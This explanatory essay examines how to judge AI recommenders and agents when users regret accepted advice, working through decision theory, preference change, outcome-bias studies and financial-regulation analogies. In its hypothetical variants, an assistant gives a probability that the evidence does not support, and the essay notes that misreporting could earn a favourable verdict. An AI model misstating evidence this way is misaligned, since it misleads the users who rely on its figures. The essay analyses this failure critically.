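# How to judge AI advice and AI agents when users change their minds after accepting

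## Why a user may regret a recommendation they accepted

Recommender systems rank films, products and jobs, conversational assistants compare options and propose one, and AI agents also make the booking or purchase. Some people who accept these proposals later regret it. Whether the system served them badly is a question for both decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and the ethics of giving advice. The answer depends a good deal on why the user regrets the choice. A sensible bet may have turned out badly, the system may have given wrong information, or the user may have come to want something different.

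The usual methods for building AI systems take little account of changes in what users want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says the dominant approach aims to satisfy a person's preferences, and objects that this aim becomes unclear once those preferences change. Economists have also largely ignored changing preferences, according to *What to Do about Preference Change* (Hargreaves Heap, 2024), even though they complicate both explanation and prescription.

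### Mara's decision

A decision support system informs or advises a user, who then chooses and acts for herself. A delegated agent is a system that the user authorises to act on her behalf. Acceptance is the moment when she adopts a recommendation or authorises an agent.

The discussion below uses one example throughout. Mara has to choose between a house far from her office and a flat close to it. Her assistant recommends the house, and she takes it. By her preferences when she accepts, the house is worth 80 if her employer keeps letting her work from home and 20 if it doesn't, while the flat is worth 60 either way. The probability that remote work continues is 0.8.

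A preference is a comparison between options. Mara prefers the house to the flat if she wants the house more. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) treats preferences as mental states that guide choice, whereas many economists have used "preference" as shorthand for what people choose. The first view is more useful here, because Mara can want the flat while she still lives in the house, and a record of her choices would miss that.

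A utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. Only comparisons between the numbers carry meaning, so doubling all of them would change nothing about what she wants. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(house) = 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68

EU(flat) = 60

The house leads by 8, but its lead depends on the probability p. The two options tie when 80p + 20(1 − p) = 60, or p = 2/3, and the flat leads at any lower probability.

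Machine-learning systems often reverse this reasoning and infer utilities from choices. The most common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × EU). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she more reliably picks the option with the higher expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many papers on recommender systems similarly assume that a user is most likely to engage with the item she finds most rewarding. Under this assumption, Mara's acceptance is evidence that the house had the higher expected utility for her. But we can't tell from it how much of that came from the 80 and how much from the 0.8, which we would need to know if she came to regret accepting.

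Four variants of the case pull these possibilities apart.

- (A) Remote work ends. The 0.8 was a fair estimate and Mara wants what she always wanted, but the house is now worth 20 to her and the flat would have been worth 60.
- (B) The assistant gave a probability of 0.8 where the evidence supported 0.5. With the right figure the expected utility of the house is 50, and the flat leads by 10.
- (C) Remote work is secure, but Mara's tastes shift. The house is now worth 50 to her and the flat 75.
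- (D) Before the assistant showed her anything, Mara valued the house at 50 and the flat at 60. The assistant's own material then moved her to 90 and 40. She takes the house and regrets nothing. (This variant leaves the uncertainty about remote work aside.)

Variant A is bad luck, B is wrong information, and C is a preference change. D is an induced preference change, meaning one that would not have happened without the system. D is included because it involves no regret, so measuring bad advice by regret would make it a complete success. Mara may have no complaint in B either, because remote work has an even chance of continuing. If it does, she will live contentedly in a house that the evidence never supported choosing.

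### Three things that go by the name of regret

Felt regret is the user's wish that they had chosen differently. Ex post loss is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one, calculated once the outcome is known. In variant A, it is 60 − 20 = 40. Decision theorists often call this loss "regret" too.

Felt regret and ex post loss can each occur without the other. Mara in A might feel no regret and say she would take the same bet again, but her loss would still be 40. If remote work is secure and the house suits her as well as she expected, she has lost nothing, but she might still lie awake in her first week wishing for the flat. People who never find out how the alternative would have turned out can have a large loss without feeling any regret.

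The size of an ex post loss also depends on whether it is measured by the user's earlier or later preferences. In C, Mara now values the flat at 75 and the house at 50, so her loss is 25 by her later preferences. By her earlier preferences the loss is zero, because she valued the house at 80 and the flat at 60.

Machine-learning papers use the word for something else again, and this is the "regret" that algorithms minimise. It is a property of an algorithm over many rounds of choice. One adds up the reward that the best single fixed choice would have earned over all the rounds, then subtracts what the algorithm's actual choices earned:

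Regret over T rounds = max over a of Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t)

Here r_t(a) is the reward that choice a would bring in round t, and a_t is the choice the algorithm made. Suppose the assistant advises a hundred people exactly like Mara, recommends the house to all of them, and remote work then ends for twenty. Their total reward is 80 × 80 + 20 × 20 = 6,800. Recommending the flat to everyone would have brought 6,000. No fixed recommendation would have done better than the house, so the algorithm's regret is zero. Twenty people still have an ex post loss of 40 each, and some of them presumably feel it, so a guarantee of low regret in the machine-learning sense does not limit any particular user's loss.

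### Which information, and whose preferences

People often frame the dispute about such cases as a choice between judging ex ante, from before, and judging ex post, from after. That framing runs two questions together. What information may the judge use: what was available at acceptance, or also what came out later? And whose preferences should the judge apply, those of Mara at acceptance or those of Mara now? Either answer to the question about information goes with either answer to the question about preferences, so there are four ways to judge. For variant C they give these values:

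| | By earlier preferences | By later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| With the information at acceptance | house 68, flat 60 | house at most 50, flat 75 |
| With the information available afterwards | house 80, flat 60 | house 50, flat 75 |

(The case does not fix what the house would be worth to the later Mara without remote work. The entry "at most 50" assumes that losing remote work would not make it more attractive.)

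In C, the later information doesn't change which home scores higher, but switching from Mara's earlier preferences to her later ones does. In variant A, her preferences stay the same, so the two columns are identical, and the later information reverses the ranking, from 68 against 60 to 20 against 60. Someone who calls the house a mistake "in hindsight" could therefore be judging it by later information or by later preferences. The ex ante standard is the top left cell. An ex post standard belongs in the bottom row, but it is ambiguous until one specifies whether it uses the earlier or the later Mara's preferences. The top right cell is useful, though it looks odd, because the later Mara may well wonder whether she would now want to have taken the gamble as it stood at the time.

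The grid fits the other two variants less well. For B, "the information at acceptance" has to mean the evidence that existed then. If it meant the figure the assistant gave, an assistant could get a favourable judgement by misreporting. D fits worse than B because Mara's preferences already favour the house by 90 to 40 when she accepts, and they stay there. The house is therefore favoured in both columns, and the 50 and 60 she started with appear in neither. Including them requires another point of comparison, the no-system baseline, which is what the user would have chosen and come to prefer had the system not acted.

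### What counts as a preference change

A preference change is a change in how the user values the same outcomes, not a change in her beliefs about them. In the expected utility formula, probabilities represent beliefs and utilities represent values. New probabilities can reverse Mara's choice without a preference change in this sense.

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the same boundary with an example. Someone offers you one of two lottery tickets, and you do not care which. Then you learn that the ticket in the left hand is the winner, and you want that one. In a loose sense your preference has changed, but you wanted a winning ticket all along. They call this a derived preference change and reserve "fundamental" for changes in the preferences that no other preference justifies. In the Mara case, "preference change" always means the fundamental kind.

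One simple test is whether Mara would still choose the house given today's facts and her original values. In A she would not. Without remote work, the house scores 20 and the flat 60 on her original values, so the facts alone explain her change of mind. In B, the future of remote work is still open, but correcting its probability from 0.8 to 0.5 has the same effect. In C she would still choose the house, by 80 to 60, but she now wants the flat, so her values must have changed. In D the test applies in reverse, because she is happy with the house even though her original values favour the flat by 60 to 50. If the material taught her nothing new about the two homes, only a change in values can explain her contentment.

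The test can miss a change in preferences. Suppose remote work ends and Mara's tastes also shift. Her old and new values now both favour the flat, so the test gives no sign that her tastes changed. It also misses a change too small to alter the ranking, such as a fall in the house's score from 80 to 65. A yes from someone who now regrets the house is therefore good evidence that their preferences changed, but a no doesn't rule that out.

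Information can also change a preference without justifying the change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The letter is information, but it changes the person rather than showing that parties fail to deliver something the person wanted from them. Something milder may be happening in D, where a photograph of a sunlit kitchen informs Mara about the kitchen and may also affect her directly. So even if the assistant gave her only true information, it may still have changed her values.

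Three kinds of case make the definition harder to apply.

Suppose Mara acquires a taste for concerts in town, and after a year she would hate to be without them. By the test this is a preference change, because her old values would still pick the house. Someone might reply that she has learned to listen, and that her skill as a listener is one of today's facts. That reply treats a concert she enjoys and a concert that bores her as different outcomes. If they are, no taste can ever change, because every shift in enjoyment is a move to a new outcome, and the definition of a preference change becomes empty. To avoid this, the description of an outcome should include what the home offers and what happens to her there, but not how much she likes it. Acquired tastes then count as preference changes. Learning to drive, however, would change the facts, because it would make the house less isolated.

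A user may regret a recommendation only because of a passing mood. On a wet Sunday in November, Mara would swap the house for the flat, but by Monday she would not. "Later preferences" should therefore mean settled ones. Strohmaier and Messerli work mostly with preferences that hold all things considered. They also discuss the idea that some preferences are more robust than others, and cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that mere desires are too fleeting to make up a person's own standpoint. There is no formula for how long a mood must last before it counts as settled, so any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

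The hardest cases involve goods that people must experience to judge. Suppose Mara has never lived anywhere quiet. Her score of 80 for the house included a guess about silence at night, and after three months she finds the silence oppressive. If she wanted rest at night and silence keeps her awake, she has learned that the house fails by her old values. But perhaps she had no earlier attitude to silence that the experience could confirm or refute, so there are no "yesterday's values" about silence by which to judge the house. Strohmaier and Messerli note that if preferences can be incomplete, preference change includes gaining a preference where there was none, and that seems the fairer description of this second case.

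### The view that people only ever learn

Some economists would reject changed tastes as an explanation. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (there is no disputing about tastes), propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When behaviour changes, they argue, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, including changes that are hard to see.

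In Stigler and Becker's model, people ultimately want what the model calls commodities, such as music appreciation, which a household produces for itself from time, skill and purchased goods like records and concert tickets. Skill at appreciating music grows with past listening. As it grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so the effective price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, had said that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, but in this model his taste stays the same. Heroin has the opposite effect on the user's capacity for enjoyment. Each use depletes the stock of "euphoric capital", which makes euphoria more expensive to produce. If demand for euphoria is inelastic, the addict uses more heroin while getting less euphoria.

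Stigler and Becker explain advertising the same way. They argue that it changes what consumers believe a product will do for them, whereas J. K. Galbraith held that it creates new desires. In their simplest version, a household gets an amount Z = g(A)·x of some commodity from x units of a product, where A is the amount of advertising and g increases with A. The effective price of the commodity is the product's price divided by g(A), so more advertising makes the commodity look cheaper. They note that the consumers' belief may be correct or incorrect.

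Applied to Mara, this would remove much of the problem. In C, she might always have wanted company, and the flat would now give her more of it because she has spent a year making friends in town. In D, the assistant's material worked like an advertisement, so the only remaining question is whether Mara's new beliefs about the house are true, which makes D similar to B. The grid would shrink to a single column, and nobody would have to choose between the earlier and the later Mara, because both want the same things.

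Stigler and Becker claim less than this use of their theory requires. They say their thesis does not "permit of direct proof" and that one should choose between the two views by how productive each is for analysis. A model can predict how many people will move from houses to flats and still misdescribe what happened in any one person's mind.

Strohmaier and Messerli grant that one can nearly always construct a model with stable preferences, but they deny that this shows that preferences are stable, since many models fit the same behaviour. Sometimes there is independent evidence about the cause. Heroin acts on the nervous system that sustains a person's preferences, so it would be surprising if it left all of them intact. Growing up and pregnancy plausibly do something similar in healthy people. On simplicity, they quote the philosopher Richard Bradley, who answers that the belief changes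 invented to keep tastes constant may be just as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace. They also quote Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who object that treating every change of taste as learning means crediting people with beliefs and preferences over an enormously detailed set of alternatives, and it is doubtful that anyone has so many.

*A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) notes that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change, and offers an alternative. It treats each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. Preferences change when different dimensions come to matter. This is a natural way to describe C. Mara knew exactly how far the house was from her friends when she accepted the recommendation, and the distance matters to her now only because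 her preferences have changed, not because she has learned a new fact.

On balance, the critics seem to have the better case, at least for judging advice. But their opponents are right, as Strohmaier and Messerli concede, that it is too easy to explain anything puzzling by postulating a preference change. An assistant's developer would find this explanation especially convenient, since it is more comfortable than admitting that the estimate was wrong. It is sensible to look first for a changed fact or a corrected belief, and to speak of preference change only when neither explains why the user changed their mind.

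### Experiences that teach and experiences that change

The case of Mara and the silence resembles a problem that philosophers have discussed for about a decade. L. A. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) distinguishes two ways a new experience can transform someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches her what something is like when she could not have learned it otherwise. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves and sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is a more ordinary example. A personally transformative experience changes what it is like to be the person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences with very different ones.

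Trying Vegemite teaches people what it tastes like but rarely changes what they care about. Having a first child does both for most people: it teaches them what the experience is like and changes what they care about. So does falling in love for the first time, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry. If living in the house only taught Mara what silence is like, she may still have her earlier values, and the advice can be judged by them. If it changed what she cares about, the judge has to decide whether to use her old values or her new ones.

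Paul argues that someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like cannot decide rationally, whichever option she picks. A rational choice requires at least approximate values for the outcomes, and she cannot assign them because nothing in her experience so far lets her predict what parenthood would be like. Cautious rules such as "pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad" do not help, because they also require these values. A lucky guess does not make the choice rational either. Paul limits her conclusion to choices based on what the experience will be like, and she sets moral and impersonal reasons aside.

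Most of the replies to Paul hold that one can know how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. Dougherty and colleagues, in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), argue that one can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience beforehand, and Strohmaier and Messerli report that they would do so using testimony and similar experiences. Richard Pettigrew proposes treating the unknown utility like any other uncertain fact. If 40 per cent of comparable parents put the value of having children at 2 and 60 per cent put it at 4, the expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Paul answers that averages are too coarse to show how any one person will find parenthood. That may be so, but it does not show that parenthood is harder to forecast than other things. Messerli and Mathony compared how well people predict their own happiness after transformative and ordinary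 experiences, and found that the predictions were wrong about equally often in both cases.

Another reply is that the unknown part of the value may carry too little weight to change which option ranks higher. Kevin Reuter and Messerli score options on several weighted criteria. In an illustration about having a child, the partner's wishes have a weight of 0.40 and are wholly in favour, finances have 0.35 and are neutral, and what the experience will be like has 0.25 and is unknown. The known criteria give 0.575 for having the child and 0.175 against. Even if the experience counted entirely against having the child, the score against would rise only to 0.425. When they surveyed people about real choices, the weight on experience was usually low enough to allow such a ranking. Chituc and colleagues object that people may give experience a low weight because it is hard to evaluate, even though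 they care about it. If so, the method will look most secure when people have given little weight to experience because they could not foresee it.

*Choosing to be changed*, another response to Paul, accepts that she has found a real problem and looks for guidance in a person's practical identity, meaning her values, commitments and social roles. Its example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in wartime Syria. She cannot know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that being a doctor and helping people in need matter to her. That gives her a reason to go that does not depend on how the work will feel. An adviser who knew this could recommend going for the same reason, and that reason would still have supported the recommendation even if Julia came home wishing she had never gone.

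## Judging the advice by what was known and wanted at the time

The ex ante standard takes both the information and the preferences from the moment of acceptance. Each option a gets the score

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) × u(a, s)

Here each s is a way things could turn out, P(s) is the probability of s at acceptance, and u(a, s) is how much the user wanted, at that time, the outcome of choosing a if s happened. The recommendation was good advice if no other available option had a higher score. If one did, the difference between the two scores measures how bad the advice was.

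For Mara, the house scores 68 and the flat 60, so recommending the house was good advice. It was still good advice in variant A, where remote work ends and she has an ex post loss of 40, because the score already included that possibility at a probability of 0.2. Variant C is also good advice with a bad result, because Mara's tastes changed only after she had accepted.

### Whose probabilities count

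P(s) could be the probability that the user believed or the probability that the evidence supported. The two are often the same, but they differ in variant B. The assistant gave Mara a probability of 0.8, at which the house scores 68 and the flat 60. The evidence supported only 0.5, at which the house scores 50 and the flat still scores 60. The advice therefore meets the standard if P(s) is what Mara believed, but falls short by 10 if P(s) is what the evidence supported.

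The belief version is a fair test of Mara, because she chose sensibly given a figure from a source she had reason to trust. It is useless for testing the assistant, because the assistant supplied that figure and would pass with any figure above 2/3, whatever the evidence, even if the estimate was careless or dishonest.

The evidence also has to include what the system should have had, or an assistant could pass by never looking. Suppose the assistant's files did support a 0.8 chance that remote work would continue, but a week earlier Mara's employer had published a notice recalling everyone to the office, and one search would have found it. How much searching is reasonable depends on how much the answer would improve her decision. Without a search, the best option scores 68. If a search could settle the question, Mara would take the house if remote work was going to continue and the flat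 if it wasn't, for an expected score of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76. The search is therefore worth the difference, 8, before anyone knows the result. An assistant that skips it to save a few seconds has advised her badly, though skipping it may be reasonable if it would take a month.

Sometimes the evidence supports only a range. If that range is 0.6 to 0.9, it includes the tipping point of 2/3, so neither home is clearly the better recommendation. An assistant that reported 0.8 without the range would still have misled Mara about how close the choice was.

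Both versions use the user's own preferences, and an adviser can be wrong about those too. If the assistant assumed that the house was worth 80 to Mara with remote work, but she would have said 65 if asked, the house really scores 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 20 = 56 and the flat was the better recommendation. (Neither version catches variant D, where the assistant's material had changed Mara's preferences before she accepted.)

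### The argument for leaving out the result

The argument for the standard has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A verdict on advice should depend only on what the adviser could control.
2. An adviser controls how carefully to investigate and what to recommend, but not which of the possible outcomes then happens.
3. Given the evidence and the user's preferences, the right option to recommend is the one with the highest expected utility.
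4. So the verdict should depend on whether the adviser investigated properly and recommended that option, and two recommendations made on the same evidence to people who want the same things deserve the same verdict, however they turn out.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute when the adviser only recommends, though it is weaker for an agent that can still influence events afterwards. Premise 3 is ordinary decision theory. Most of the disagreement is about premise 1. The earlier example of a hundred people exactly like Mara, twenty of whom lose remote work, supports it. Calling those twenty recommendations bad and the other eighty good implies that the assistant should have told the twenty something different, but it had no way to identify them.

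Judging advice by how it turned out would also give advisers an incentive to recommend options with a small chance of disaster. Suppose a third home has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 65 to Mara and a 10 per cent chance of being worth nothing, because the ground under it may be unstable. Its expected utility is 58.5, below the flat's 60. But if advisers are marked by whether the client ended up better off than with the alternative, recommending the third home earns a good mark nine times in ten, and recommending the flat earns a bad mark equally often.

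The incentive argument is a reason not to judge advice by single results or by merely counting successes, but it doesn't rule out using long-run averages, in which luck tends to cancel out. Someone who averaged the gains and losses of many clients would get 58.5 for the unstable home and 60 for the flat, and so would reach the right answer.

### How people judge a decision when they know how it ended

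The result of a decision tends to influence how people judge its quality, and psychologists distinguish two ways this happens. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more probable beforehand than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the probabilities are fixed and known. If Mara decides in variant A that 0.8 was obviously too high, she may be showing hindsight bias. If she accepts that 0.8 was fair but still calls the recommendation poor, she is showing outcome bias.

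Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for the second of these in five experiments. They gave participants the same probabilities the decision maker had, so the outcome was no evidence of what that person knew.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. Seven of the last eight participants said, when asked, that they should not have considered the outcome, but their ratings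 still showed the bias.

The third experiment used a gamble much like Mara's. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, and 40 participants rated his choice from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so the gamble's result affected their ratings even when he had declined it.

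Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment is the closest to advice. A patient can't decide about a procedure and will accept whatever the physician recommends. Other staff would carry out the procedure. The analysis left out ratings from participants who thought that outcomes ought to count. Good outcomes still raised the rating of the decision by 2.90 points on the 60-point scale, and the rating of the physician's competence by 3.41 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These effects are small, but the researchers had told participants to imagine that future patients would use the competence ratings to choose a physician, so even a small bias would have led some patients to choose a physician because of luck.

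In a fifth experiment, 111 students said whether they would let another student choose for them. They imagined that this student picked one of two decks of cards, and that the participant and the student each won $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing student had reasoned better, because the black card from the unknown deck was a reason to switch, while the winning student had switched after a red card, which was a reason to stay.

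In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online. They registered their hypotheses in advance and showed each person only one outcome. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, they rated it 1.76 and 0.90. The differences were 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, larger than in the original, although the change of design makes the two studies hard to compare. The replication used only one scenario. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the results can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

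The word "bias" doesn't clearly fit everyone in the replication. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). But most of the others said that the outcome should count. They weren't failing to apply the ex ante standard, because they didn't accept it, at least once they had read how the operation went. Their opinion doesn't refute premise 1, but a company that tells a disappointed user that the advice was sound may be appealing to a standard the user doesn't share.

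The effect also appears outside medicine. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by König-Kersting and others in which outcomes affected trust in financial agents even when chance alone had determined those outcomes. They also cite a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people were more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances were already high, and they suggest that outcome bias was operating before any result was known. If so, people may put too little care into a decision that will probably turn out badly, even when the care would help just as much.

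### The same standard in financial regulation

American financial regulation applies the ex ante standard to brokers' recommendations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) covers broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and on their own account. When a broker-dealer recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer, it must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. Compliance "will be evaluated as of the time of the recommendation (and not in hindsight)".

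The rule matches the evidence version, because the broker is judged by what they reasonably knew, given reasonable diligence. A broker in the assistant's position in variant B therefore could not defend the advice by pointing out that the customer believed the figure.

The rule is more lenient than the formula in one respect. A broker need not find the single best of all possible investments, because several may serve the customer well and nobody can compare everything on the market. The broker should generally consider reasonably available alternatives that the firm offers. Suppose a third home would have scored 70 for Mara but was on a list that the assistant had reasonably decided not to search. If the formula is applied to every home on the market, the house she was advised to choose falls 2 points short, but a rule like the SEC's would still allow that advice.

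The rule is stricter about motives. A broker may not put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, and can't satisfy the rule by disclosure alone. When the SEC proposed the rule, it said that recommending a product to win a sales contest would breach the duty of care. The formula doesn't include motives. If a developer had paid the assistant's maker to promote the house, and the house scored highest anyway, the recommendation would still be good advice by the formula. One might still reasonably want to know about the payment, because the flat may score higher for the next user.

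The prudent investor rule applies to trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit. Most American states have adopted it in some form, usually from the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994. It also judges a trustee's decision by the circumstances at the time, not by hindsight. It differs in considering the whole portfolio, so a risky holding may be prudent if the other holdings balance it. Mara has only one home, so nothing balances its risk, and her score of 20 for the house without remote work should already reflect that.

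A trustee also keeps making decisions after the first purchase. Under the SEC's 2019 rule, a broker must act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation but has no duty to monitor the account afterwards. An investment adviser's duty generally includes continuing advice and monitoring, as Paul Hastings' *SEC Adopts Rules & Interpretive Guidance* (2019) explains. Where the duty continues, the "not in hindsight" standard applies to each decision separately, and a sound first decision does not excuse neglecting the investment for years.

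Regulators have begun to extend these duties to automated advice. SEC staff guidance from 2017 held robo-advisers, which manage portfolios by algorithm, to the same duties as other registered investment advisers. For generative AI, the main American statement comes from FINRA, the industry body that oversees broker-dealers. Its annual oversight report of December 2025 reminds firms that their existing obligations still apply when they use generative AI, and it discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Goodwin (2026) notes that FINRA reaffirmed its commitment to technical neutrality and stressed continued human oversight. So a broker-dealer presumably can't avoid the 2019 rule by having a language model write the recommendation. But the reminder doesn't rule on any particular piece of AI advice, and it leaves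 open how to establish what a model "reasonably knew". An assistant that recommends homes is outside both the SEC's rule and the prudent investor rule, which serve here only as analogies.

### Three objections

Suppose the assistant had good reason to expect what happens in variant C, perhaps because most people who have lived as Mara has and leave the city for a quiet house want to be back within a year. The formula counts only what she wanted when she accepted, so the assistant would still pass by 68 to 60 even if it never mentioned this to her. The formula therefore seems to excuse bad advice.

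A defender of the standard can reply that a forecast of Mara's tastes is also information that existed at acceptance. If she cared about whether she would be content later, as most people do, she would have wanted to hear the forecast before deciding, so withholding it failed her by the preferences she had then. Financial regulation offers a partial parallel. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* of April 2023 says advisers should consider a client's age, time horizon and likely need for cash, and should update this information when they have reason to think it has changed, for instance after a birth, a divorce or retirement. These are mostly changes of circumstance, often ones that have already happened, so this falls short of a duty to predict tastes. The reply also doesn't apply to a user who doesn't care what she will want later. Even for Mara, it shows only that the assistant should have told her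 about the likely change. How much that change should count in the recommendation depends on how to weigh earlier preferences against later ones.

Another objection is practical. Nobody can apply the evidence version without knowing what evidence the system had, and the user rarely does. Baron and Hershey accept the underlying point. When a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, they say, a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. Suppose half of all assistants recommend the house only when the evidence supports 0.8, and the other half do so when it supports 0.5. If remote work then ends, the probability that Mara had one of the careless assistants rises from 0.5 to

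0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.71

If remote work continues, the probability falls to about 0.38. Using the outcome this way is compatible with the ex ante standard, because it only helps to estimate what the evidence was. Once a record shows that 0.8 was a fair estimate, the fact that remote work ended should not change how we judge the advice.

So the objection is a good reason to keep records. The SEC's 2019 rule came with new requirements for brokers to record certain information they collect from retail customers or give to them. The consultancy iason reports that FINRA lists auditability among the risks of AI agents and advises firms to consider tracking what agents do. For Mara's assistant, a useful record would contain her stated preferences, the documents it retrieved, the searches it ran and the probability it gave her, all with dates. The record wouldn't need to explain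 everything that happened in the model, because the evidence version depends on what the evidence supported. An investigator could also check later which public information was available on the day. But the company that built the assistant usually holds the record, so the user needs some right to see it or an independent inspector who can.

The last objection is that the standard does nothing for the person left worse off. In variant A, hearing that the advice was good won't get Mara out of a house that no longer suits her. This is true, but judging the advice doesn't have to settle who bears the loss. A company could cover her moving costs if remote work ended within a year, or offer her a right to cancel, without admitting that the assistant had advised her badly. Fire insurance works on the same principle, since nobody has to show that buying the house was a mistake before the insurer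 pays.

When advice is bad, the size of the fault differs from the size of the loss. In variant B, if remote work ends, the house leaves Mara 40 worse off than the flat, and if it continues, 20 better off. When she accepted the advice, the house was therefore worse by an average of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 10. Compensation for her actual loss would start from the 40. If remote work continues, she has no loss to compensate and may never complain. The assistant's estimate was just as wrong in that case, and someone should still correct it before it reaches the next user.

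## Judging the advice by how things turned out

An ex post standard can use everything learned after acceptance and still value the outcome by the user's earlier preferences. It mostly measures luck when applied to a single case, and is much more informative when applied to many outcomes together. Mara's ex post loss is 40 in variant A, but her loss from the same recommendation would have been zero if remote work had continued.

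### A thousand Maras

Suppose the assistant recommends the house to 1,000 people with Mara's preferences, each with a 0.8 probability of keeping remote work. About 800 of them get 80 and about 200 get 20:

(800 × 80 + 200 × 20) / 1,000 = 68

That is the expected utility the house had at acceptance. The flat would have given everyone 60, so the house's average outcome is 8 higher, the same margin as under the ex ante standard. The house also has the lower average loss. With the house, 200 people lose 40 each, an average of 8 across all 1,000 people, while with the flat, 800 people lose 20 each, an average of 16. The best available score in each case doesn't depend on what the assistant recommended, so the option with the highest average score always has the lowest average loss.

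A handful of cases isn't enough to judge the advice by how things turned out. The score of a single house has a standard deviation of 24, so the average over n independent cases has a standard error of 24/√n. With nine clients, the standard error is 8, as large as the house's lead over the flat. With 1,000, it is about 0.8.

An investigator outside the company can also use averages to detect bad advice, without seeing the assistant's records or knowing which documents it had read. In variant B the evidence supported a probability of only 0.5, so about 500 of the 1,000 people keep remote work and the average is 50, which is 10 below the flat.

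The two standards agree only under certain conditions, one of which is that preferences stay fixed. Suppose all 1,000 people follow variant C, where remote work is secure but tastes shift. The average is 80 by their earlier preferences but 50 by their later ones. That is the same average as in variant B, even though the assistant's estimate was sound.

The cases also have to be representative. If all 200 unlucky people report back but only 200 of the lucky ones do, the average report is again 50. And if all 1,000 people work for the same employer, they keep or lose remote work together, so their outcomes provide little more evidence than one person's would.

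Finally, someone has to observe the outcomes. If the company checks after six months and the employer recalls its staff after two years, every house will appear to be worth 80. The rejected option is even harder to observe, because none of these people lived in the flats they turned down. In Mara's case the flat is worth 60 either way, but an evaluator usually has to estimate what the alternative would have been like.

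Even when all this holds, a good average can hide bad advice to some of the people in it. Suppose half of the 1,000 are certain to keep remote work, the other half have a 0.6 probability of keeping it, and the assistant could have told them apart. The house still averages 68 overall, but only 56 for the second group. Recommending the flat to that group would have raised the overall average to 70. The average should therefore cover only people about whom the assistant had the same evidence.

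### Why the number of regrets is a poor measure

Counting the users who regret a choice is easier than measuring how much each of them gained or lost. But counting regrets can make the worse option look better, just as marking advisers by their successes favoured the home on unstable ground. Suppose a gamble is worth 61 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, while a safe option is always worth 60. If users learn how both options turned out and regret any loss, however small, about 90% of those who choose the safe option will regret it, compared with about 10% of those who gamble, even though the gamble is worth only 54.9 on average.

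| | Users who regret it | Average loss | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10% | 6.0 | 54.9 |
| Safe option | 90% | 0.9 | 60.0 |

A count treats missing out on one point the same as losing 60, so the gamble scores higher even though it is worth 5.1 points less on average.

Mara's choice has the same problem at some probabilities. If remote work had a 0.6 chance of continuing, the house would be worth 56 and the flat 60, but 40 per cent of people would regret the house and 60 per cent the flat. For any probability between 1/2 and 2/3, an assistant that tried to minimise the number of regrets would recommend the house even though the flat was worth more.

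Real people probably wouldn't mind losing one point. The number of regrets then depends on how large a loss has to be before it bothers them, and on whether they ever hear about the alternative. A company could reduce that number by hiding the alternative from them.

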